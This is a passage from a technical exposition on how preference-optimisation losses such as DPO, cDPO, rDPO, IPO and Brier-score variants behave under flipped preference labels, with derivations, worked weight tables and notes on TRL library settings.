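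The sigmoid loss gives up convexity instead. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that the unhinged and sigmoid losses achieve robustness in opposite ways. For a pair with m = 2, DPO gives the correct label a weight of 0.12 and the flipped label 0.88. When scaled to match DPO at m = 0, the unhinged loss gives both labels 0.50, by keeping up the weight of pairs that the model already ranks as labelled. The sigmoid loss, scaled the same way, gives both 0.21, mainly by cutting the weight of the contradicted label. Only the sigmoid loss makes a flip less harmful in absolute terms. It reduces the shift per flip from 1 to 0.42, while the unhinged loss leaves it at 1.

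Nishimori and colleagues apply this theory to preference data. They prove that a model earns a higher average true reward than its reference if its implicit rewards rank every pair of responses correctly. They also prove that a symmetric loss leads to such a ranking despite random flips. But the theorem behind this guarantee covers the logistic loss too, which DPO uses. DPO's optimum keeps the ranking under random flips, so the same guarantee would apply to DPO with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. The guarantee doesn't set a minimum size for the improvement.

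The result is weaker when flip rates vary between pairs. Each pair's clean loss is then multiplied by its own factor, 1 − 2η_x, which changes the pairs' relative weights. Ghosh and colleagues show that minimizing the noisy loss still gives the clean optimum if some model in the class reaches zero loss on clean data. Otherwise, the noisy solution's clean loss can be up to 1/(1 − 2η_max) times the best achievable, where η_max is the highest flip rate of any pair. This factor is five at η_max = 0.4. No model can reach zero loss when preferences are contested, so only this weaker guarantee applies to preference data.

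Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses also handle one-sided bias, such as an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to an older model's, because randomly swapping the order of the responses evens out the flip rate. But swapping does not change which pairs the annotator gets wrong. When the older model wrote the better response, the label is certain to be wrong, so 1 − 2η_x equals −1 and a symmetric loss pushes the margin in the wrong direction.

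All these theorems concern averages over unlimited data. In a finite dataset, flips also make the average push less reliable. Under a symmetric loss, each pair pushes by +e(m) or −e(m), with mean (1 − 2η)e(m) and variance 4η(1 − η)e(m)². Estimating the mean with the same relative precision takes about 13 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 40 per cent as at 20 per cent.

A model can also memorise a finite dataset when its loss is symmetric. Olmin and Lindsten trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with artificially corrupted labels, using mean absolute error, which for two classes is twice the sigmoid loss. Networks that started from random weights stayed accurate on clean test images, while networks trained with cross-entropy, the many-class version of DPO's loss, memorised the wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten then used mean absolute error to continue training networks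 that had already had 500 epochs of cross-entropy. These networks behaved much like the cross-entropy ones, and their mean absolute error on the training data was lower than that of the networks started from random weights. The networks started from random weights had stayed robust because they were stuck in a local minimum, which the symmetry theorem does not explain.

### Why no loss is both symmetric and proper

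Suppose that a fraction P of the labels on a pair favour the better response. The average push on its margin is Pw(m) − (1 − P)w(−m). For a loss to be proper with DPO's link, this push has to be zero where σ(m) = P, which is where P/(1 − P) = e^m. Since P can take any value between 0 and 1, the condition is

w(−m)/w(m) = e^m at every m.

A symmetric loss has a weight ratio of 1. The two requirements can both hold only at m = 0, unless the weight is zero everywhere, in which case the model learns nothing.

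Olmin and Lindsten prove that a strictly proper loss cannot be robust to label flips, for any number of classes. They call a loss robust if flips leave its optimum unchanged. A strictly proper loss has its only optimum at the label frequencies in the data, and flips change those frequencies, so the optimum moves.

The Brier score therefore has the same ratio, e^m, as DPO, even though it is bounded and redescending. At m = 4, it gives a correct label a weight of 0.0006 and a flipped one 0.035, while DPO gives them 0.018 and 0.98. If every pair had the same margin, flipped pairs would have the same share of the total weight under both losses, and both would settle at the same margin, where the gradients from correct and flipped pairs cancel.

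The two losses differ in how they weight a flipped pair relative to pairs at other margins. DPO gives a flipped pair at m = 4 about twice the weight of a pair on which the model is undecided, while the Brier score gives it about a seventh of the weight of an undecided pair. A redescending loss can therefore protect what the model learns from undecided pairs, even if the ratio between the weights for the two possible labels of one pair is as large as under DPO.

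With any proper loss, flips pull the predicted probabilities towards one half, as they do in DPO. Olmin and Lindsten prove that these probabilities are less certain on average than the true ones and are not calibrated, meaning they do not match how often predictions agree with the clean labels. The ranking does not change. In a two-class toy problem, flipping labels with probability 0.2 lowered accuracy on clean test data only from 99.2 to 98.4 per cent, but the network became visibly less certain.

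Symmetric losses err in the other direction, even when all labels are correct. Under the sigmoid loss, the best prediction is 1 whenever more than half of the labels favour a response, and 0 otherwise. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two summaries, the DPO optimum with clean labels is a margin of 0.41, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more popular summary by 58 relative to the reference model. Under the sigmoid loss, the best margin is infinite at any β. The penalty for leaving the reference model therefore no longer sets a finite optimum, and in practice only stopping training limits the drift.

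Olmin and Lindsten conclude that there is no theoretical reason to prefer a robust loss to a strictly proper one, because both preserve the ranking and neither yields calibrated probabilities from noisy labels. Their conclusion assumes a flexible model, as the Long and Servedio example shows. Calibration also matters more in DPO than in a classifier that only has to pick the right class, because the size of the margin determines how often the language model generates each response.

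### Influence functions and the redescending test

The case for redescending losses rests on a tool from robust statistics, the influence function, which measures how far a small amount of bad data moves the solution. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the loss on clean data, and θ*(η) those that minimise it when a fraction η of the pairs have flipped labels. The influence function is the rate at which θ*(η) changes with η, starting from η = 0. At each optimum the average gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

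influence = −H⁻¹ · (average gradient on flipped pairs),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. Flipped pairs do more damage if their gradients are large, or if H is small and the clean data hold the parameters only loosely in place.

Fujisawa and colleagues consider a flipped pair, in which the labelled loser is really the better response, and let the loser's implicit reward go to infinity. They call a loss redescending if the pair's influence then goes to zero. Because they assume that H stays positive and ∇log π stays bounded, whether a loss is redescending depends on the weight it gives pairs with very negative labelled margins. They report that five existing losses are not redescending. The last column of the table below is calculated from the standard form of each loss, with ε as the noise parameter.

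| Loss | Main idea | Bounded, according to Fujisawa and colleagues | Redescending, according to Fujisawa and colleagues | Weight as z → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic loss | yes | no | 1 |
| IPO | squared loss on the margin | no | no | infinite |
| cDPO | label smoothing | yes | no | 1 − ε |
| rDPO | correction for a known flip rate | yes | no | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) |
| Dr. DPO | less weight for pairs with a high loss | yes | no | 0 |

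The first four verdicts match the calculation. At ε = 0.2 the limiting weight is 0.8 for cDPO and 1.33 for rDPO, so rDPO's correction for a known flip rate gives strongly contradicted labels more weight than DPO does.

The verdict on Dr. DPO looks wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues give its objective as −β′ log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)], where β′ controls the reweighting. Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to σ(z)^(1/β′) · σ(−z), which goes to zero as z goes to minus infinity for any finite β′. The influence function they derive for their own loss, Hölder-DPO, contains the factor σ(z)^γ · σ(−z), where γ is a setting of that loss. The two expressions are identical when γ = 1/β′. Dr. DPO therefore seems to have the property that Fujisawa and colleagues claim to be the first to provide, unless training uses batches of a single pair, in which case it reduces to DPO.

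Passing the test is also a limited guarantee, because the test considers only a vanishingly small share of flips and an infinitely confident model, and assumes that other data keep H from shrinking. The Brier score passes, but on a pair that shares no parameters with others, flips move its optimum exactly as they move DPO's, because both losses are proper. As the margin grows, the weight of the flipped label falls, but so does the curvature that limits its effect. A redescending loss protects the model only where correctly labelled pairs with smaller margins hold the shared parameters in place.

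Hölder-DPO has a parameter γ that trades properness against symmetry. Fujisawa and colleagues train with an approximate objective whose weight is proportional to σ(z)^γ · σ(−z)², which gives a weight ratio of e^((2−γ)m). At γ = 1 the ratio is e^m and the loss is the Brier score, which is proper. At γ = 2, their default, the ratio is 1 and the loss is symmetric. With that setting, σ(z) can still rank pairs by how suspect their labels are, but is not a calibrated probability that a label is correct.

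## Label smoothing and correction for a known flip rate

Two of the best-known robust variants of DPO keep its logistic loss and add one noise parameter, ε, which is the user's estimate of the flip rate. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO* (2023). Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO). Both methods assume random flips, but they change the gradient in opposite directions.

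### Two losses from one noise model

If random flips occur with probability ε, a model that gives the labelled winner a probability of σ(z) should expect to see the recorded label with probability (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The matching maximum-likelihood loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

Chowdhury and colleagues start from this likelihood loss and reach cDPO through Jensen's inequality, which here replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of two logarithms:

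cDPO(z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

The result is an upper bound on the likelihood loss. It is also an instance of label smoothing, an older technique against overfitting in which a classifier's target for the labelled class is 1 − ε instead of 1. rDPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label where cDPO adds it, and then rescales:

rDPO(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Both reduce to DPO at ε = 0. Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, they also have a simpler form:

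cDPO(z) = ℓ(z) + εz

rDPO(z) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds a constant penalty for each unit of labelled margin, while rDPO adds a constant bonus. rDPO therefore amounts to label smoothing with a negative parameter, −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −1/3 at ε = 0.2.

### What happens to the gradient weights

Differentiating the simpler forms gives the weights:

cDPO: w(z) = σ(−z) − ε

rDPO: w(z) = σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

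Chowdhury and colleagues state the same result in their Lemma 3.2. Each method shifts DPO's weight by a constant that doesn't depend on the pair. The table shows the effect at ε = 0.2. Each cell gives the weight of a correctly labelled pair, the weight of the same pair with its label flipped, and the ratio of the second to the first.

| True margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, ratio 1 | 0.30, 0.30, ratio 1 | 0.83, 0.83, ratio 1 |
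| 1 | 0.27, 0.73, ratio 2.7 | 0.07, 0.53, ratio 7.7 | 0.60, 1.06, ratio 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.12, 0.88, ratio 7.4 | −0.08, 0.68 | 0.45, 1.21, ratio 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.98, ratio 55 | −0.18, 0.78 | 0.35, 1.32, ratio 3.7 |

cDPO's weight reaches zero at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here, and is negative beyond that point. A pair whose labelled margin has grown past 1.39 therefore pushes its own margin back down. Below that point cDPO reduces every weight by the same amount, which costs a correctly labelled pair a larger share of its weight than it costs a flipped one. The ratio is therefore higher than DPO's, and it grows without limit as the margin approaches 1.39. Past that margin, correct and flipped pairs both push the true margin down.

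Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO gives a flipped pair more weight than DPO does. They argue that correct pairs also gain weight and outnumber the flipped ones, so the average update still moves faster in the right direction. The ratio of a flipped pair's weight to a correct pair's supports this, since under rDPO it never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, or 4 at ε = 0.2. If the true flip rate is also 0.2, flipped pairs hold 40 per cent of the total weight at m = 2, compared with 65 per cent under DPO, and their share never passes one half.

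Part of rDPO's extra force is only a matter of scale. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε leaves its minimum where it was and turns the weight into

(1 − 2ε)σ(−z) + ε,

which lies between ε and 1 − ε. On this scale rDPO's weight at z = 0 is 0.5, as in DPO, and a flipped pair at m = 2 has a weight of 0.73, less than DPO's 0.88. Adam and similar optimisers largely cancel the factor anyway. The rescaled formula also makes clear what kind of loss rDPO is: a mixture of the logistic loss, with share 1 − 2ε, and the unhinged loss, with share 2ε and a constant weight of 0.5. As ε approaches one half, rDPO becomes the unhinged loss, which is symmetric.

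### Double smoothing

cDPO's loss is exactly what DPO's loss would be on average if someone deliberately flipped each recorded label with probability ε. If a fraction η of the labels are already flips, a label ends up reversed when one of the two flips occurs without the other, which has probability

η(1 − ε) + ε(1 − η) = η + ε − 2ηε.

On a pair where all competent annotators agree, cDPO therefore settles where σ(−m) = η + ε − 2ηε. The weights give the same result. Correct pairs push m up with weight (1 − η)(σ(−m) − ε), flipped pairs push it down with weight η(σ(m) − ε), and the difference, σ(−m) − (η + ε − 2ηε), is zero at that point.

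DPO already lowers its confidence to match the flips in the data, and cDPO lowers it again. With η = ε = 0.2, the cancelling margin falls from DPO's 1.39 to 0.75. With η = ε = 0.4, it falls from 0.41 to log(0.52/0.48), about 0.08. In this second case, at β = 0.1, the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the better response falls from 58 to 2.2. In the loan example, the reference model favours the false summary by 148 to 1, and a factor of 2.2 would only reduce that to about 67 to 1.

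The ranking stays correct as long as both rates are below one half, because 1 − 2(η + ε − 2ηε) equals (1 − 2η)(1 − 2ε), which is then positive. But the average push toward that ranking is weaker. At m = 0 it is half of that product. For η = ε = 0.4 that is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for DPO on the same data and 0.50 for DPO on clean data.

cDPO therefore seems a poor remedy for flips that a model would otherwise average out. The better argument for it is that, during memorisation, DPO keeps raising the labelled margins of flipped pairs, while cDPO stops raising any pair's margin at log((1 − ε)/ε), whether the label is right or wrong. How much protection this gives depends on β. With ε = 0.1, the margin stops at 2.2, which allows the odds of a wrongly preferred response to grow by a factor of 81 at β = 0.5 and by about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. IPO, the squared loss named in Mitchell's title,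 also has a finite target margin.

### Why rDPO is unbiased

rDPO is built so that flips cancel in its average. Take a pair with true margin m and let flips occur at rate ε. The expected rDPO loss is

(1 − ε) · rDPO(m) + ε · rDPO(−m).

Expanding both terms gives ℓ(m) the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1 and ℓ(−m) the coefficient [−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0, which leaves only ℓ(m), DPO's loss on the correct label. So if ε = η, the average rDPO loss over noisy data equals the average DPO loss over clean data for any policy.

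A constant can achieve this because random flips change only the even part of the weight, multiplying it by 1 − 2η. rDPO raises that part from DPO's ½ to 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), so when ε = η the flips bring it back to ½. cDPO lowers it to ½ − ε, and the flips then shrink it further.

rDPO's correction removes bias but increases variance. Flipping a label changes DPO's loss by m and rDPO's by m/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.4 the variance that flips create is 25 times as large. Chowdhury and colleagues report a variance of ε(1 − ε)[ℓ(m) − ℓ(−m)]² for the loss before division by 1 − 2ε, which equals ε(1 − ε)m². They call it bounded because they assume that the policy's scores, and hence its margins, are bounded. Their theorem implies that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs on clean labels.

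### A loss with no lower bound

The assumption of bounded margins hides rDPO's main weakness, which is that its loss has no lower bound. As the labelled margin z grows, DPO's loss, ℓ(z), approaches zero, but rDPO's loss, ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), goes to minus infinity. The weight rDPO gives a pair never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4, so the pair's gradient keeps pushing the margin up however well the model has fitted the pair.

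This constant push is harmless where correct and flipped pairs share parameters, since the flipped pairs push the other way. Nothing opposes it on features that belong to a single pair, so a model with spare capacity can lower the rDPO loss indefinitely by memorising every label, including the wrong ones. In a one-parameter calculation where a pair's margin z rises at a rate equal to its own weight, rDPO with ε = 0.1 takes about 64 units of time to bring z from 0 to 10. DPO takes about 22,000, because its weight shrinks exponentially as z grows.

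Sampling variation causes the same problem on shared features, even if the user knows the flip rate exactly. Suppose 1,000 pairs test one feature, all annotators would agree on them, and η = ε = 0.2. The expected number of flips is 200, with a standard deviation of about 13. If the sample contains 220 flips, the margin settles where σ(−m) = (0.22 − 0.20)/0.6, at about 3.4. If it contains 180, correct labels outweigh flipped ones at every margin, and m grows without limit. Roughly half of such groups would contain fewer flips than expected. DPO also has an infinite optimum on unanimous pairs with clean labels, but it approaches that optimum more and more slowly.

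Chowdhury and colleagues confine the parameters to a ball of fixed radius in their theory, but in practice early stopping and a low learning rate have to keep them bounded.

### What a wrong ε does

The flip rate is almost never known, so it matters how each loss behaves when ε and η differ. Let P be the share of competent annotators who prefer the better response and P̃ = P + (1 − 2P)η the share of recorded labels that favour it. cDPO settles at a predicted probability of

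ε + (1 − 2ε)P̃,

and rDPO at

(P̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

provided that this lies below 1. If P̃ is 1 − ε or more, rDPO has no finite optimum. The table gives the resulting margins when the true flip rate is 20 per cent. With clean labels DPO's best margin would be infinite on a unanimous pair and 1.39 on a pair where annotators split 80 to 20.

| ε | cDPO, unanimous | rDPO, unanimous | cDPO, 80–20 split | rDPO, 80–20 split |
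|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | no limit | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | no limit | 0.29 | 2.94 |

If ε is too low, rDPO keeps part of DPO's bias but still ends up closer to the clean optimum than DPO does. If ε is too high, rDPO exaggerates real but moderate preferences. With a true flip rate of 0.2 and ε set to 0.3, an 80 per cent preference becomes a 95 per cent prediction, and any preference above about 83 per cent becomes a certainty. Someone unsure of the flip rate should therefore guess low with rDPO. No ε corrects cDPO for label flips. Every positive value moves its optimum further from the clean one, so using one is worthwhile only if the protection against memorisation makes up for that.

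### How to choose ε

For rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's dialogues. They compared how often each trained model's implicit rewards ranked the labelled winner higher on part of the test set, chose 0.1, and used the same value for cDPO without tuning it separately. This accuracy is a reasonable criterion even though the test labels are noisy, because the better model still scores higher on average. If a model ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly and labels are flipped at random at rate η, its measured accuracy is η + (1 − 2η)a on average. At η = 0.2, a real difference of 5 points therefore shrinks to 3.

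The loss on held-out labels would be a worse guide for choosing ε. With enough data, it would be lowest at ε = 0 whatever the flip rate, because the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the recorded labels, including the flipped ones.

However, the ε that gives the highest accuracy is not an estimate of η. With unlimited data and a flexible model, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all rank every pair correctly, and rDPO's ε does not affect the sign of the margin. Differences in accuracy come from limited data, optimisation and memorisation, so the choice of 0.1 is not evidence that 10 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong.

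Recorded frequencies don't identify the flip rate either, since flips and honest disagreement affect them in the same way, but the data do give an upper limit. If labels flip at random with probability η, no model can predict them correctly more than 1 − η of the time. So if a model predicts held-out labels with 95 per cent accuracy on a large group of pairs, the flip rate in that group is at most about 5 per cent. Carefully relabelling a random sample measures the rate more directly. With 400 pairs and a true rate of 20 per cent, the standard error is only 2 points, and the harder problem is deciding which disagreements are errors.

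### Smoothing as a trade of bias against variance

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat the label on a pair as a random draw that favours one response with probability q. They look for the smoothing parameter that brings the gradient from this single draw closest to the average gradient over all draws. Without smoothing, the single-draw gradient is right on average but varies from draw to draw. With a parameter of 0.5, the label has no influence, so the gradient doesn't vary.

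Smoothing with parameter α sets the target to 1 − α when the label favours the response and to α when it doesn't. If squared distance from q measures the error, the expected error is q(1 − α − q)² + (1 − q)(α − q)², which is smallest at α = 2q(1 − q). For an 80–20 pair this is 0.32, far more than is used in practice. If the measure only counts whether the gradient is exactly right, the best α is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

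But training averages over many pairs, which reduces variance and leaves bias as it was. For N pairs that share the same features and the same q, the same calculation gives

α = 2q(1 − q) / [N(2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)].

At q = 0.8, the best α falls from 0.32 for one pair to 0.08 for ten pairs and 0.009 for a hundred, so heavy smoothing helps only when the model has very few examples of a kind. Huang and colleagues tested their values in simulated logistic regressions with between two and five training examples per parameter. Setting α to the smaller of q and 1 − q gave a lower average test loss than training without smoothing. However, the simulation used the true q, which no dataset contains. This α makes the smoothed target equal the true probability whenever the label agrees with the majority, so the model was trained on the true probability for most examples.

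Confidence Aware Label Smoothing, proposed for real preference data, estimates α during training. It sorts pairs into bins by the model's confidence and sets α in each bin to the share of labels that contradict the model's predictions, blended with a starting value. This adds very little computation, because the training step already produces the predictions. Once the estimate settles, a response favoured by a fraction q > ½ of the labels receives a predicted probability of 1 − 2q + 2q², which is the same double smoothing as in cDPO. For example, a pair on which everyone agrees, but with 20 per cent of its labels flipped, has q = 0.8 and ends at 0.68, as it does under cDPO with ε = 0.2. The theorem behind the method treats q as the true value to recover, so it offers no way to separate flips from honest disagreement. The estimate of α also depends on the training labels, so when the model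 begins to memorise them, fewer labels contradict its predictions and the smoothing decreases.

### Estimating reliability pair by pair

A single ε spreads suspicion evenly, though some labels are much more doubtful than others. The likelihood loss that Chowdhury and colleagues started from already makes such distinctions. They fault it for bias, since its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. When ε = η, though, its minimum for a flexible model is in the right place, because the predicted frequency of recorded labels then matches the actual one exactly when σ(m) = P. Its weight is

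(1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)].

The weight ratio is the same as rDPO's, 2.7 at m = 2 and ε = 0.2, but both weights fall to zero at large margins. A flipped pair has a weight of 0.23 at m = 2 and 0.05 at m = 4, compared with 1.21 and 1.32 under rDPO. The loss is also bounded below, so pairs the model already fits well contribute almost no gradient. But the loss is no longer convex, and it gives almost no weight to correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks badly wrong.

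RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025, arrives at similar weights by expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. The hidden variable is whether a label is correct. In one step the algorithm calculates the probability of this, which for a common flip rate ε is

c = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

In the other step it trains on cℓ(z) + (1 − c)ℓ(−z), whose weight is c − σ(z), and updates its estimate of how reliable the labels are. With ε = 0.2 and z = −2, c is 0.35 and the weight is 0.23. This matches the likelihood loss exactly, because expectation-maximisation maximises the same likelihood. If c depends only on z and ε, the procedure is therefore no better than a fixed loss at separating flipped pairs from hard ones. Doing better requires further information, such as which annotator supplied the label.

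Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), by Xu and colleagues, replaces the shared ε with a flip probability that a logistic regression predicts for each pair. Training alternates between fitting this predictor and updating the language model. The predictor uses the length and perplexity of the responses and the size of the implicit reward margin. Length and perplexity can give two pairs with the same margin different flip probabilities. The margin comes from the model being trained, so it carries over that model's mistakes. None of these features proves that a label is wrong. If long responses are both harder to judge and harder for the model to learn, FA-DPO will discount correct labels on the pairs where they would help the model most.

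POWER-DL, from *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) by Rashidinejad and Tian, updates the preference labels during training. Each pair starts with its recorded label, which the method shifts towards a value at which the pair's gradient vanishes. With a soft label s between 0 and 1, the logistic loss pushes the margin z with weight s − σ(z), so that value is the model's own prediction, σ(z). Rashidinejad and Tian designed this to counter reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in rewards learned from responses that the dataset covers poorly. It also reduces the influence of flipped labels, but only if the model learns the correct preference from other pairs before fitting the flipped ones.

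*DPO-PRO* allows for uncertainty in the preference probability instead of estimating whether a label is wrong. It optimises against unfavourable values of that probability, which is equivalent to adding an overconfidence penalty to DPO. cDPO also discourages overconfidence, but *DPO-PRO* concentrates its penalty on pairs where the preference signal is weak.

### What the software offers

Most people who train with DPO encounter these losses as library settings, and those settings have changed. In 2024, *DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used TRL library, described both methods. A positive `label_smoothing` value turned on cDPO. Adding `loss_type="robust"` selected rDPO instead, which used the `label_smoothing` value as its flip rate.

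The current page, which gives version 1.10.0 as the latest stable release, lists fifteen loss types and no longer mentions cDPO. Hugging Face now describes `label_smoothing` as a parameter for rDPO and for EXO, an unrelated preference loss. For rDPO, the value must be at least 0 and below 0.5 because the formula divides by 1 − 2ε, and the page gives 0.1 as a typical value. Going by this description, an old script that sets `label_smoothing=0.1` with the default loss would now run ordinary DPO, so anyone reproducing a cDPO result needs to know which version produced it. The page does not list FA-DPO, RE-PO or POWER-DL as loss types.

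cDPO remains available elsewhere. Baseten, a company that hosts model training, documents a `label_smoothing` option that enables it, with a permitted range that includes 0.5. At that value the weight is σ(−z) − 0.5, which is zero at the start of training, and the model learns nothing from the labels. In TRL itself, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* advises users who want a different objective to subclass the trainer and override its `compute_loss` method. For cDPO the change amounts to adding εz to each pair's loss.

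## Squared losses on the margin and on the probability

cDPO and rDPO adjust DPO's logistic loss, while Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and SquareχPO replace it with a squared error. IPO squares the distance between the labelled margin and a fixed target, and SquareχPO squares the error of the predicted probability. Despite their similar formulas, IPO gives strongly contradicted pairs the most weight and SquareχPO gives them almost none.

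### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO to fix a weakness that DPO has even when every label is right. If a pair has only one recorded label, the observed preference is 100 per cent, even if the true preference is 80 per cent. DPO's best margin is then infinite, and no value of β keeps the model near its reference. They attribute this to RLHF and DPO in effect maximising the log-odds of the preference probability, which are infinite at a probability of 1. IPO instead maximises the probability itself, minus the same KL penalty.

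The resulting loss on a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h = z/β is the labelled margin before multiplication by β. (The IPO paper writes τ for β.) In terms of z the loss is (z − ½)²/β², so the target is always z = ½, and β determines how far the model's probabilities have to move to reach it. At the target, training has multiplied the odds of the labelled winner by e^(1/(2β)), which is 148 at β = 0.1 and 2.7 at β = 0.5.

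The same limit applies to a wrong label that the model has memorised completely. At β = 0.1, the odds of the worse response can grow by a factor of 148 under IPO and about 3.5 billion under cDPO with ε = 0.1.

Minus the slope with respect to h gives IPO's weight, up to a constant factor:

w = 1/β − 2h.

IPO's weight starts at 1/β, reaches zero when the labelled margin h reaches the target, and turns negative beyond it. As h falls below zero, the weight grows without limit. A flipped pair whose true margin has reached the target has h = −1/(2β), so its weight is 2/β, twice its starting value. As long as true margins stay between zero and the target, a flipped pair's weight can at most double, as under DPO. The unbounded part of IPO's weight matters only for pairs whose margins other pairs have pushed well past the target.

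### Why random flips only shrink the target

Take a pair on which all competent annotators agree, and let h now be its true value. Correct labels push h up with weight (1 − η)(1/β − 2h), and flipped labels push it down with weight η(1/β + 2h). The net push is

(1 − 2η)/β − 2h,

which is zero at h = (1 − 2η)/(2β). With 20 per cent of labels flipped, IPO therefore settles at 60 per cent of its clean target.

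In a linear model the same shrinkage applies to everything at once. Write t for the target, v for the features of the better response minus those of the worse one, and s for the label, which is +1 if right and −1 if flipped. The loss (s·θ·v − t)² equals (θ·v − s·t)², because s² = 1. This is ordinary least squares with targets of +t and −t, and its solution is

θ = t · E[vvᵀ]⁻¹ · E[s·v].

Under random flips, s averages 1 − 2η for every pair, so the noisy solution is exactly 1 − 2η times the clean one. Every margin shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign. This holds even if no linear model fits the clean data well.

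Manwani and Sastry, in *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011), call a method noise-tolerant if training on noisy and on clean data gives the same error rate on clean data. By that definition, least squares tolerates random flips in a linear model. The logistic loss does not, as Long and Servedio's example showed. This is surprising, since the squared loss has the less restrained weight of the two. The explanation is in the expansion

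(h − t)² = −2th + h² + t².

Only the first term depends on the label. It is the unhinged loss, which is symmetric. The h² term penalises large margins of either sign equally. DPO's loss is also the unhinged loss plus a penalty that doesn't depend on the label, but that penalty isn't quadratic, so weakening the unhinged term changes the direction of the solution as well as its length.

Clean labels would give the same shrunken target with a larger β, namely β/(1 − 2η). At η = 0.2, IPO with β = 0.1 behaves on average like training on clean labels with β = 0.167. Someone who tunes β for the best results may therefore correct for random flips without knowing there are any.

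*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that an IPO-trained model gives the labelled winner the higher probability only if the target is large enough to overcome the reference model's preference, so the model may still prefer the wrong text after training. In the loan example, the reference model favours the false summary by 148 to 1, and clean training at β = 0.1 would make the two summaries equally likely. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the false summary stays about 7 times as likely, and β would have to be below 0.06 to make the correct one more likely. As with DPO, only the implicit reward still ranks the correct summary higher despite the flips.

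### Uneven flips and extreme pairs

The argument fails if the flip rate depends on the pair, because the mean of s then varies between pairs. Suppose that some pairs of summaries differ only in accuracy and others only in brevity, by one unit each. Annotators get 40 per cent of the accuracy labels wrong, since checking facts is hard, but none of the brevity labels. IPO then learns a score of 0.2t per unit of accuracy and t per unit of brevity. If a summary is one unit more accurate than its rival but half a unit less brief, clean labels would have put it ahead by 0.5t, but the model puts it behind by 0.3t. With a uniform flip rate of 20 per cent, it would still lead by 0.3t.

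DPO makes the same mistake here. A loss closer to a count of misranked pairs can avoid it, because a larger lead on brevity does not lower the count. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that the sigmoid loss and two similar losses can tolerate uneven flip rates if a parameter in the loss is high enough. All three are non-convex, which makes them harder to minimise.

Pairs with extreme feature differences are a separate problem. In an example with ten pairs that depend on one shared parameter, nine have a feature difference of 1 and correct labels, and the tenth has a difference of 5, perhaps because its responses are much longer. If the tenth label is correct, IPO brings the margin z of the nine ordinary pairs to 0.21. If it is flipped, their margin settles at 0.06. One wrong label in ten therefore removes 71 per cent of the margin, whereas random flips at a rate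 of 10 per cent would remove 20 per cent on average. DPO is also vulnerable, since its margin would grow indefinitely if the tenth label were correct but settles at 0.26 when that label is flipped.

### The Brier score

SquareχPO uses the Brier score, σ(−z)². Since the slope of σ(−z) is −σ(z)σ(−z), the weight is

w(z) = 2σ(z)σ(−z)².

It is 0.25 at z = 0, peaks at 0.30 when z = −0.69, and falls towards zero as z decreases further. The table compares the three losses, each scaled to a weight of 1 at the start of training.

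| Labelled margin z | IPO | DPO | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| −2 | 5 | 1.76 | 0.74 |
| −4 | 9 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| −8 | 17 | 2.00 | 0.003 |

Because the Brier score is proper, its weight ratio is still e^m, as under DPO. The net push on a group of pairs with the same true margin m is

(1 − η)w(m) − ηw(−m) = 2σ(m)σ(−m) · [σ(−m) − η].

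The bracket is DPO's net push. The factor in front is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.21 at m = ±2 and 0.035 at m = ±4. The factor therefore reduces the influence of groups of pairs with extreme margins relative to groups on which the model is undecided. Suppose 20 per cent of labels are flipped both in a group whose margin has reached 4 and in an undecided group. The first group pushes its margin down with 61 per cent of the force with which the undecided group pushes up under DPO, but only 4 per cent under the Brier score. The factor depends only on the size of the margin, so it equally suppresses correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks badly wrong.

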